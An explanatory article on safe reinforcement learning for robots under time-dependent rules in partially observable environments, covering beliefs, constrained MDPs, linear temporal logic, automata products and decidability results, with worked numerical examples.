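# Safe reinforcement learning under time-dependent constraints in unknown, partially observable environments

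## What problem is being solved, and why is ordinary reinforcement learning not enough?

Reinforcement learning is a method for building a controller by trial and error. A program called an agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new situation and returns a number called the reward. Over many rounds, the agent shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Nobody has to specify how the environment works, which makes the method attractive for robots and vehicles. It also makes the method dangerous there, because the agent learns that an action is harmful by taking it.

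*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where the system must perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition covers both a controller that becomes safe only after a thousand crashes in a simulator and one that never crashes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard algorithms mainly optimise performance on the task and don't guarantee safety during training or afterwards.

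Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes*, posed an especially hard version of the problem, in which the controller does not know the environment's probabilities, cannot see its full state, and must obey a rule about how events unfold over time.

### States, actions and rewards

The basic model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the agent sees the state of the environment and picks an action. The next state follows with a fixed probability, which depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T(s, a, s′) is the probability of landing in s′ after taking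 action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The usual way to score one is by its expected discounted reward,

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its face value. Kaelbling and colleagues give a second reading of the same formula: it is the total reward the agent can expect if the run stops at each step with probability 1 − γ.

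Under this score, an MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the agent does not need to remember the past or track time. Most standard algorithms rely on this property, but it no longer holds once the state is hidden or the rule depends on time.

### Hidden states and beliefs

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent never sees the state s. Instead, it receives an observation o with probability O(o | s). Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building where some corridors look like corners and the robot sometimes turns too far. If the robot maps its latest observation straight to an action, it does the same thing in places that look alike.

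So the agent has to remember what it has seen and done. This record is its history, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and a history-dependent policy assigns each history a probability distribution over actions. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that histories grow without limit, and the best policy may depend on the whole history.

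There is a way to compress them. The belief b is the probability the agent assigns to each hidden state, given its past actions and observations. Kaelbling and colleagues call it a sufficient statistic: once the agent has the correct belief, the rest of the history adds nothing about the present state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

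The sum gives the probability of reaching each state s′ after the action. The factor O(o | s′) then weights that probability by how likely the observation o is in s′, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

A robot assigns probability 0.2 to the next cell being hazardous. Its sensor reads "clear" for 90% of clear cells, but also for 30% of hazardous ones. The robot stays where it is, so the cell does not change and only the observation affects the estimate. It takes one reading, which is "clear". The probability that the cell is hazardous and the sensor reads "clear" is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the probability that the cell is clear and the sensor reads "clear" is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The probability of a hazard therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.72), or about 0.077.

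If the sensor's errors are independent, a second "clear" reading lowers the figure to about 0.027, and a third lowers it to about 0.009. More readings would never bring it to zero, because the sensor sometimes reads "clear" over a hazard.

The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives more than zero probability. For the robot, it is {clear, hazardous} both before the first reading and after the third. The support discards a lot of information, but it can be updated without knowing the POMDP's probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) updates it from the POMDP's graph alone, which records what can follow what but not how likely it is. Updating the belief requires those probabilities, and errors in them can make it wrong. Suppose the sensor reads "clear" over 60% of hazardous cells. Then the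 correct probability of a hazard after one "clear" reading is 0.12/0.84, about 0.14, nearly double what the robot computed, while the support is the same.

Moving need not shrink the support either. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row, where each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. The goal is the third cell, and the other three look identical. An agent starts by assigning equal probability to those three. After moving east twice without seeing the goal, it assigns 0.736 to the far right cell, but still 0.100 and 0.164 to the two on the left, because moves can fail.

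### Rules as a separate cost

To state a safety rule, the usual device is a second signal alongside the reward. A constrained MDP, or constrained POMDP if the state is hidden, has a cost c(s, a) and a limit d, and the task becomes

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Zaccaria and colleagues discount the cost in this way, while Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, add up the cost without a discount. The choice matters because, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of a collision at the start.

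Subtracting a safety penalty from the reward combines task performance and safety in one number, and Hogewind and colleagues note that this balance is hard to get right. For some problems, no penalty value works. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a constrained problem where no weighted sum of the rewards can induce the best policy. This can happen, for example, when a patrol robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms. If a fixed weighting makes one room more rewarding, the robot stays there, and if it makes the rooms equally rewarding, the robot earns the same reward whether or not it moves.

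### Four difficulties

The full problem combines four difficulties. Most methods relax at least one of them, so it pays to keep them apart.

The agent does not know the transition probabilities T or the observation probabilities O. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) contrasts probabilistic model checking, which computes exactly how likely a system is to stay safe but needs a complete model, with reinforcement learning, which needs no model but does not compute this probability. The paper takes a middle position, assuming that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable each one is.

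The rule is about hidden states, but the agent sees only observations. Even if the robot above knew every probability exactly, it would still face a 7.7% chance that the next cell is hazardous.

In one experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), the agent must avoid driving around a school during school hours. A fixed list of forbidden locations can't express this rule, because the same street is allowed at other times. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) mentions a speed limit that changes along a drive, written as a separate threshold ξₕ for each time step h. Other rules concern order, such as "recharge before entering the tunnel", and require the agent to remember what has already happened. Temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, can express these rules.

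Wang and colleagues require only the final policy to satisfy their safety rule. Carr and colleagues require every policy π₁, …, πₙ that the agent uses in training to satisfy the rule, and the last one must also earn the most reward. Meeting this stricter requirement is most of the problem for a robot that trains on a factory floor, though it hardly matters for one that trains in a simulator.

The difficulties also make one another worse. The robot handles hidden state mainly through its belief, which it calculates from the sensor probabilities, so the belief is unreliable when those probabilities are unknown. An agent that must be safe from the first step may also be too cautious to gather the data that would improve its estimates. Brorholt and colleagues warn that in the extreme case this caution prevents all exploration.

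### Why trial and error breaks rules it has not yet learned

Exploration usually involves chance. Under the common ε-greedy scheme, which Brorholt and colleagues use, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows what it has learned. With ε = 0.1, a run of 100 steps contains about ten random actions. The agent picks these without checking whether they are harmless or fatal, and a large penalty for crashing has no effect until the agent has crashed.

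Carr and colleagues counted safety violations in six small grid worlds with hidden state, such as a maze of traps and a pursuit by a faster robot. They trained an ordinary learner (REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly) for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation possible in each. Averaged over the six worlds, it committed 3,153 violations during learning, or one in about 63% of episodes. After learning, it still committed 1,023. In the maze, a policy that acted at random lasted about 12 steps before it hit a trap. These are toy worlds with sparse rewards, chosen to be hard, and the rates would differ elsewhere. But the results give reason to doubt that training alone will eliminate violations.

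Most theoretical work assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that safety problems often break this assumption because they contain "fatal states" which the agent cannot leave. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel dropped the assumption and required the agent to keep a way back to its safe starting state. They proved that imposing this condition exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is likely to exist, so they enforced a stricter condition that is easier to compute.

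*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent whose performance is guaranteed to approach the best possible in every computable environment. Such an agent can never stop testing alternatives, because some environment might reward the one it neglected. The paper proves that, unless near-maximal reward is available forever, every event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach, with probability one. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. Few engineers would ask for so strong a guarantee. The theorem does not apply if the designer can exclude some environments in advance, which is an argument for having such knowledge.

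Two simpler results support the same conclusion. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can act or abstain in each of N rounds. Abstaining always yields zero and reveals nothing. Suppose acting is equally likely to yield +1 every time or a loss proportional to N. An agent that ever acts risks the large loss, and one that never acts may give up N in total reward. Either way, its expected shortfall grows in proportion to N, so more rounds don't reduce its average shortfall per round. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves a similar result for an agent that starts with a set of actions it knows to be safe. If even exact measurements inside the set give no information about actions outside it, the agent can never safely leave, and it gives up a fixed amount of reward in every round.

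So safe learning requires some knowledge from outside the learning process. This may be a map of possible transitions, a fallback action that is always safe, a mentor to ask, or an assurance that similar actions have similar effects. When a method is presented as safe during learning, readers can check which of these it assumes.

### Three kinds of promise

"Safe" also means different things in different guarantees. Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven formulations, and for most purposes three kinds of promise are enough.

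The strictest guarantee is that violations have probability zero under the model's assumptions. In the paper's notation, P[c(sₕ, aₕ) ≤ ξₕ] = 1 at every step h. For the robot, this guarantee depends on the belief support. While "hazardous" is in the support, the robot may not enter the cell, whether the probability is 0.2 or 0.009.

A weaker guarantee limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in a run to δ. Whether it holds depends on the probabilities in the robot's belief. With δ = 0.1, the robot may enter one cell whose hazard probability is 0.077, but not two such cells, since the chance of at least one hazard would then be about 0.15 if the cells are independent. When the transition probabilities are estimated from data, the estimates may also be wrong. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) requires the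 bound to hold for the worst transition probabilities in a set learned from samples. The set contains the true probabilities only with high confidence, so the guarantee involves both the risk of an accident and the risk that the set excludes the true probabilities.

The most common safety guarantee bounds the expected cost, as in the constrained MDP. Suppose entering a hazardous cell has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.5 per run, without discounting. The robot may then enter six cells like the one above, at an expected cost of 0.46, but the chance that at least one is hazardous is about 0.38.

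Wachi and colleagues link the last two promises by noting that the probability of any violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. A designer who wants at most a 10% chance of a violation can therefore limit the average number of violations to 0.1 and use the methods built for average cost. A limit on the probability does not guarantee the same limit on the average, and Mestres and colleagues stress that the two formulations are not equivalent. For example, a controller that commits one violation in every run has the same average as one that commits a hundred violations in 1% of runs and none in the rest, but the probability of a violation is 100% for the first and 1% for the second.

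## How is a time-dependent safety rule stated precisely?

"Time-dependent" can mean three things. A rule may concern the order of events. For example, a hospital robot must not enter ward B before visiting disinfection room A. A limit may depend on the time of day, like a ban on driving past a school during school hours. Or a limit may change between episodes, as when a delivery robot is allowed 20 minutes on the pavement during Monday's round but only five during Tuesday's.

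If the designer knows the timetable in advance, a time-dependent rule needs no new theory. The designer adds the time to the state, making it a pair such as (street, minute of the day), and "not this street between 8:00 and 15:00" becomes a fixed list of forbidden states. This greatly increases the number of states, so 200 streets become 288,000 states. For machines that move continuously, engineers can instead use barrier functions to impose limits that change over time. A limit that drifts without a timetable, as when brakes wear, is harder to handle because the agent has to keep re-estimating it from measurements.

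A constrained MDP can express a limit that changes between episodes by replacing d with dₖ in episode k. The limit stays fixed within each episode, such as Monday's round, but behaviour that the agent learned under Monday's looser limit can break Tuesday's tighter one.

Order rules do need a new language, because what the robot may do in a given place depends on what it has done before.

### Linear temporal logic

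Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in the 1970s, states rules about infinite runs. The designer chooses some basic statements, called atomic propositions, such as "the robot is in A", and labels each state of the environment with the ones that are true there. A run through the states then produces a sequence of labels, called a trace. Formulas follow the grammar

φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ,

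where p is an atomic proposition, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". X ("next") and U ("until") are the only basic temporal operators, and the others are abbreviations built from them.

| Formula | Reading | True at step t when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at step t + 1 |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step r ≥ t, and φ is true at every step from t to r − 1 |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at some step r ≥ t |
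| G φ | always φ | φ is true at every step r ≥ t |
| φ W ψ | φ weak until ψ | φ U ψ is true, or G φ is true |

"Never enter B before visiting A" is written (¬B) W A. The robot stays out of B until it reaches A, or forever if it never does. The same rule can be written with the past operator O ("once") as G (B → O A), which means that whenever the robot is in B, it has been in A at some point. Lidell and Piterman (2026), in *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA*, note that past operators don't let a designer express any new rules, but can make formulas exponentially shorter.

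It is easy to write the wrong formula. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) compiles 22 formula templates from 245 requirements in the robotics literature. It gives the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F (kitchen ∧ F office), but this formula also accepts a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again. To exclude that run, the designer must add (¬office) U kitchen.

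Unlike W, U requires the robot to visit A eventually, so a robot that stays in its dock forever breaks (¬B) U A even though it never enters B. The template that Menghi and colleagues call "past avoidance" uses U, so a designer who chooses it only to keep the robot out of B also requires the robot to visit A.

LTL can also count steps. "Reach A within two steps" is A ∨ X A ∨ X X A, where ∨ means "or". Long deadlines make such formulas unwieldy, so timed logics attach a time interval to each operator. *MightyPPL* (2025), which describes a tool for checking timed rules, includes a rule that requires a robot to visit several locations in order within every window of m time units. Another rule, as written in English, allows the robot into one location only if it has *not* visited another within the last m time units. The formula printed beside it requires that the robot *has* visited the other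 location, so a designer who copied the formula would enforce the opposite rule.

### Safety rules and liveness rules

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define a safety rule as one where every infinite trace that violates it starts with a bad prefix, a finite sequence of events that breaks the rule no matter what follows. For (¬B) W A, every bad prefix contains a visit to B with no visit to A before it or at the same step.

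A liveness rule, such as F A, has no bad prefix, because however long the robot has put off visiting A, it may still go. Many rules combine safety and liveness. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a new, computer-checked proof of a classic theorem that every property of infinite runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the strong until (¬B) U A is equivalent to (¬B) W A together with F A.

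This distinction determines what we can learn about a rule by watching a robot. Amjad and colleagues study a version of LTL with three possible verdicts after a finite run: the rule certainly holds, it certainly fails, or the verdict is open. For (¬B) W A, the verdict is open until the robot reaches A or B, and then it is final. For F A, the verdict can be "holds" or "open" but never "fails". For G F A, which requires the robot to visit A infinitely often, the verdict stays open forever if the robot can always go to A or stay away.

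An engineer can count violations of a safety rule in the training logs, but not violations of a pure liveness rule, because no finite episode can violate one. A promise of "no violations during learning" is therefore meaningful only for the safety part of a rule.

### Building the automaton

An automaton is a finite machine that reads the labels one at a time and stores only the information needed to check the rule. Three states are enough for "never enter B before visiting A", one for each verdict.

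| Automaton state | Reads neither A nor B | Reads A | Reads B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Waiting | Met | Broken |
| Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Suppose the robot crosses two corridors, visits A, crosses another corridor and enters B. The automaton's states are "waiting", "waiting", "met", "met" and "met". If the robot enters B without visiting A, the automaton moves to "broken" and stays there. The automaton doesn't store when the robot visited A or how often, because neither affects the rule.

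Formally, this is a deterministic finite automaton, a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F). Q is the set of automaton states, Σ is the set of possible labels, δ(q, σ) is the next automaton state after reading label σ in state q, q₀ is the start state, and F is the set of accepting states. The automaton accepts bad prefixes, so F contains only "broken". Every safety formula in LTL has an automaton of this kind.

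### Turning history into a present state

The robot can now track the automaton's state as it moves. Suppose it starts in the middle cell, C, of a three-cell corridor, A – C – B. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1. If the robot knows only its current cell, it has no good policy in C, because moving towards B is allowed only if it has already visited A.

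The product construction replaces the environment state s with the pair (s, q), where q is the automaton state. Its transition probabilities are

P×((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where L(s′) is the label of the cell that the robot enters. The environment moves by chance as before, and the automaton follows whatever happens. From (C, waiting), a move towards A leads to (A, met) with probability 0.9 and to (B, broken) with probability 0.1. From (C, met), a move towards B leads to (B, met) with probability 0.9, and the rule allows that.

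The robot can reach seven of the nine pairs, because it can't be in A or B while the automaton is still waiting. The rule about history is now a list of forbidden pairs, the three that contain "broken". The pairs form an ordinary MDP, so standard algorithms work again, and the probability of breaking the rule is the probability of ever reaching a forbidden pair. If the robot has to deliver something to B, it can keep the rule with probability at most 0.9, by heading for A first. If it can also stand still, it can satisfy (¬B) W A with certainty by never leaving C, but then it delivers nothing.

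The product has up to |S| × |Q| states, and |Q| can be very large. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) translates LTL into several kinds of automata of asymptotically optimal size. For the deterministic kinds, that size is still doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case. The automata for short rules like the one above stay small, and the construction by Lidell and Piterman creates automaton states only when a run reaches them.

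The more serious limitation is that the automaton needs the true labels as input. If the robot can't tell whether it is in A or in a room that looks like A, it also doesn't know which state the automaton should be in, so both s and q are hidden from it.

### Rules about the infinite future

Some rules have no bad prefixes for an automaton to detect. One example is "keep returning to the charger", written G F charger. Menghi and colleagues call rules of this form patrolling. In their example, a robot must patrol three locations, but after one full round it alternates between the first and the third forever. This violates the rule because the robot visits the second location only once.

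A Büchi automaton handles such rules by accepting any infinite run that passes through accepting states infinitely often. For G F charger, two states are enough. The automaton enters the accepting state whenever the robot is at the charger and the other state whenever it isn't.

No deterministic Büchi automaton can express "eventually stay in the dock for good", or F G dock, because it would have to distinguish the robot's last departure from the dock from earlier ones, which look the same when they happen. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which departure is the last, but unrestricted guessing is a problem in an environment with chance, because the right guess may depend on outcomes that haven't happened yet.

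The limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) is a compromise that allows only finitely many guesses. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines it by splitting the states into an initial part and an accepting part, which contains all the accepting states. The automaton may jump from the initial part to the accepting part without reading a label, which is called an ε-move. Inside the accepting part, every label leads to exactly one next state, and the automaton cannot make ε-moves or return to the initial part.

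For F G dock, the automaton stays in its initial part until it jumps. The jump amounts to guessing that the robot will never leave the dock again. If the robot does leave, the automaton enters a trap state and rejects the run. In the product, this jump (the ε-move) becomes an extra action for the agent, which changes the automaton state but not the environment. The agent can't undo a wrong guess, so a premature jump can make the automaton reject a run that satisfies the formula, but the agent can guess differently in the next episode. Premature jumps don't change the optimum, because a policy that jumps later produces the same run and has it accepted.

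Bozkurt and colleagues show that the best policy on the product depends only on the current pair and maximises the probability of satisfying the formula in the original environment. Their learner finds this policy without knowing the transition probabilities, or even which transitions are possible. However, it must observe the state, and it can break the rule while it learns.

### Rules about beliefs

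If the state is hidden, a designer can write the rule about something the agent does know, namely its belief. The logic for this came from a different problem. Kwon and Agha (2004), in *Linear Inequality LTL (iLTL)*, wanted to describe networks of many similar devices, and replaced the atomic propositions of LTL with linear inequalities on a probability distribution over states, of the form

a₁ P[s₁] + … + aₙ P[sₙ] < b,

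or the same with another comparison sign. The temporal operators keep their meaning but now apply to a sequence of distributions.

*Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Large Scale Systems* (Kwon, 2006) shows how a rule about the distribution of states differs from a rule about states. Each device in its example alternates between Run and Sleep, so the probability that any single device is always in Run is zero. If 50 of 100 devices start in each state, half of them are running at every step, and the rule G (P[Run] ≥ 0.5), which requires at least half to be running at every step, holds. If all 100 start in Run, the share running alternates between 1 and 0, and the same rule fails. The rule about the distribution suits an operator who cares about the network's total capacity, but not one who cares about a particular device.

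For a single robot, the distribution represents the robot's uncertainty about where it is, rather than the share of a crowd. Wang and colleagues use iLTL this way and extend it so that an atomic proposition can be defined by any function f of the belief b, linear or not, and is true when f(b) > 0. They also allow deadlines on "until". The belief changes with every observation, so two runs of the same policy can produce different belief sequences, and only one of them may satisfy the formula.

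In the paper's example, the belief in an unsafe set should eventually stay below 0.1, and the belief in a goal set should eventually stay above 0.8. The printed formula joins these conditions with "or", although the explanation requires both. As printed, a robot satisfies the formula even if its beliefs settle at 0.85 for the goal set and 0.15 for the unsafe set. Replacing "or" with "and" would fix that, but the rule would still put no limit on the first thousand steps, because "eventually always" makes it a liveness rule even though it is meant to ensure safety. A rule that keeps the robot safe throughout would have to include G (b(unsafe) < 0.1).

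In the earlier example, a sensor reading of "clear" lowered the robot's probability of a hazard in the next cell from 0.2 to 0.077. The rule "enter only if I assign the hazard less than 0.1" now allows the robot to enter. Although the sensor model and the arithmetic are correct, about one in thirteen such entries meets the hazard and so breaks the rule "never enter a hazardous cell", which is about the true state. The belief rule can also be too cautious. Before the reading, it keeps the robot out, although four out of five such cells are clear.

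The robot can check a belief rule at every step because it always has access to its own belief. The belief can therefore also be paired with an automaton, as the product above does with visible states. But the rule's reliability depends on the accuracy of the sensor model. If the sensor misses hazards twice as often as the model specifies, the robot still goes in, and it meets the hazard on one entry in seven.

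A rule that covers the whole belief sequence, such as G (b(unsafe) < 0.1), can be easier to satisfy with worse sensors. For example, if the hazard is a chemical spill and the robot can detect it once inside the cell, the robot's belief will sometimes jump to 1, which breaks the rule. Without that detector, the belief stays at 0.077 and the robot keeps the rule, even though it drives through just as many spills. Satisfying a belief rule therefore does not measure how many accidents the robot avoids.

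### Safe at each moment, or safe for the whole run

The rule G (b(unsafe) < 0.1), where G means "always", limits the risk at each moment separately, not the total risk over the run. The robot that entered six cells at a risk of 0.077 each would satisfy the rule at every step, yet have a 38% chance of meeting at least one hazard.

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, separate the two promises. For a run of length T and a tolerated risk δ, they are

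Pr[xₜ is safe] ≥ 1 − δ for every t ≤ T, and

Pr[xₜ is safe for every t ≤ T] ≥ 1 − δ.

The statements differ only in where "for every" appears. If each step has an independent 1% risk of violation, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

If the risks at different steps are not independent, a limit on the risk at each step is even less informative about the risk over the whole run. A robot that is certain to crash exactly once, at a random step out of 100, has a 1% risk at each step and a 100% risk over the run. If the only danger is a hidden fault that makes the robot unsafe at every step of 1% of its runs, the risk is 1% both at each step and over the whole run.

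Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the specification P≥λ(φ), which requires the trace of a whole run to satisfy the entire formula φ with probability at least λ. In the product, the probability of ever reaching "broken" must therefore be at most 1 − λ.

A designer can also derive the risk allowed at each moment from the risk allowed over the whole run. Vahs and colleagues divide a run into M intervals between sensor measurements. If their controller keeps the risk in each interval to at most δ′, and a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one, the probability of a safe run is at least (1 − δ′)ᴹ. To keep the total risk to δ, the designer therefore needs δ′ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M). For a total risk of 10% over 100 intervals, that is about 0.105% per interval. The paper prints the formula as 1 − δ^(1/M), which allows 2.3% per interval and guarantees a safe run with a probability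 of only 10% instead of the intended 90%.

Adding the risks of each step is nearly as good and needs no assumption about how the risks are related. The chance of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so a limit of 0.1% at each of 100 steps keeps the risk over the whole run to 10% or less.

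## What can be decided or certified when the state is hidden?

Suppose the agent knows every transition and observation probability but cannot observe the state directly. Finding the policy most likely to satisfy the rule is then a planning problem. The product construction still applies, but the agent now holds a belief over pairs (s, q) of environment state and automaton state.

Standard algorithms solve this problem when the states are visible, but what can be decided when they are hidden depends largely on whether the designer wants the constraints satisfied with the highest possible probability, with probability one, or with any probability above zero.

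### Why no algorithm can always find the best policy

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that a basic planning question is undecidable, namely whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. They proved the same for policies that run forever, whether scored by discounted reward, total reward, average reward or the avoidance of bad states.

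The problem is difficult partly because an agent can have infinitely many possible beliefs about even a two-state model. For example, suppose a machine is either on or off and has no sensor. Action 0 turns it off with probability 1/2 if it is on, and action 1 turns it on with probability 1/2 if it is off. If p is the probability that the machine is on, action 0 changes p to p/2 and action 1 changes it to p/2 + 1/2. Starting from p = 0, the actions 1, 1, 0 give 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375. In binary, 0.375 is 0.011, which lists the three actions in reverse order. The belief therefore records every action the agent has taken.

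Records like this let a POMDP encode problems already known to be undecidable. The underlying theorem is that emptiness is undecidable for probabilistic finite automata, which amount to POMDPs without observations. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (Rote, 2024) gives three proofs of it.

Settling for an approximate answer does not make the problem decidable. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) recalls that no algorithm can always tell whether the best success probability is at least 99% or at most 1%, even when one of the two is guaranteed to hold.

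With a deadline of, say, 20 steps, the agent can have only finitely many histories, so a planner can in principle compare all policies. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that this makes questions with a fixed horizon decidable, while the same questions are undecidable without one.

### Why certainty is easier than high probability

If the designer requires a policy to keep the rule with probability one (almost surely), only the support of the belief b matters, which is the set of states with b(s) > 0. Let p(s) be the probability that the policy keeps the rule when the true state is s. From belief b, the policy keeps the rule with probability Σₛ b(s) p(s). This weighted average equals one exactly when p(s) = 1 for every state in the support, so a policy that succeeds almost surely from one belief also does so from every other belief with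 the same support.

A POMDP with n states has infinitely many beliefs but at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports. Baier, Bertrand and Größer (2008), in *On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata*, used this to decide whether some policy reaches a target almost surely. Their algorithm pairs each state with a support and solves the resulting fully observable MDP. It extends to rules such as G F A, which require the agent to visit A infinitely often, by adding an exit that the run takes with probability 1/2 whenever it leaves A. The agent can do so with probability one exactly when it can reach the exit with probability one.

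The same algorithm handles reach-avoid rules such as (¬B) U A, because the planner can turn every B state into a trap and then only has to solve for reaching A. But it can be very slow. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) notes that almost-sure reachability is EXPTIME-complete, which means it can be solved in exponential time, but no algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case. Twenty states allow about a million supports, and 40 allow about a trillion.

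For G F A, it is harder to decide whether some policy satisfies the rule with positive probability than whether one does so with certainty. Baier and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always decide the positive-probability case for such rules. Their proof relies on an automaton that one can picture as an engine the agent must keep restarting forever. Restarting the engine while it is hot destroys it, and each successful restart leaves it hot. Every minute, a hot engine stays hot with probability λ and otherwise cools down, but the agent can't see which.

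If the agent waits kᵢ minutes before restart i, the engine survives forever with probability

∏ᵢ (1 − λ^kᵢ).

This product is zero for any fixed wait, however long. If the agent waits one minute, then two, then three, and so on, and λ = 1/2, the product is about 0.29. So the agent needs ever longer waits, and it can't count them with finite memory. The exact value of λ matters too. Suppose the agent waits one minute twice, two minutes four times, three minutes eight times, and so on. The engine then has a positive chance of surviving forever if λ is 0.49 and no chance if λ is 0.51. The possible transitions are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only supports can't distinguish them.

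| Question about a known POMDP | Reach A: F A | Keep returning to A: G F A | Eventually stay in A: F G A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a policy succeed with probability one? | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Can a policy succeed with probability above zero? | Decidable | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Can a policy exceed a given threshold, such as 0.9? | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

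The undecidable entry in the first row means that no algorithm can always compute whether a given support allows almost-sure success for F G A. The averaging argument covers every rule, so each support still either allows it or doesn't. But a run can settle in A almost surely even though the agent is never certain that it has settled, so the supports alone are not enough to determine whether it does.

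Chatterjee and colleagues point out that real controllers have finite memory. If the designer accepts only finite-memory policies, every question in the first two rows becomes decidable for all LTL rules. However, their upper bound on the memory required is 2^(3·d·|S|) memory states, where |S| is the number of states in the model and d is the number of priorities (labels that encode which infinite runs the automaton accepts). With two priorities and ten states, that is 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. The threshold questions remain undecidable even for finite-memory policies.

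### Environments that sometimes reveal their state

These negative results depend on uncertainty that can build up without limit. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) study environments where this can't happen. They call a POMDP weakly revealing if, under every policy, the belief support almost surely shrinks to a single state infinitely often. A system that keeps resetting, with a visible signal at each reset, has this property. In a strongly revealing POMDP, whenever the system enters a state, there is a positive chance that the observation identifies that state.

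Without revelations, an analysis of supports can lead to false conclusions. Suppose a system starts in state q₀, moves to q₁ at a random time, stays there and sends no signals. The support soon becomes {q₀, q₁} and never changes. Because q₀ remains in the support at every step, a planner that looks only at supports may conclude that the system keeps returning to q₀ forever, when it never returns after leaving. For weakly revealing POMDPs, Belly and colleagues rule out this kind of error by proving that if a policy succeeds almost surely in the model built from supports (with suitable priorities), some policy also succeeds almost surely in the POMDP.

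For strongly revealing POMDPs, the threshold problem also largely goes away. Asadi and colleagues show that a planner can approximate, to any chosen accuracy and in exponential time, the best probability of satisfying any LTL rule. The planner first finds the states from which the agent can satisfy the rule almost surely. It then maximises the probability that the agent reaches one of them and knows that it has. Because revelations keep occurring, a finite horizon is enough to approximate this probability.

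The first revelation can take a long time. Belly and colleagues construct a weakly revealing POMDP with n + 2 states in which no revelation is possible before step 2ⁿ − 1. With 12 states, that is step 1,023. Many sensors, like the hazard sensor in the earlier example, never reveal the state with certainty.

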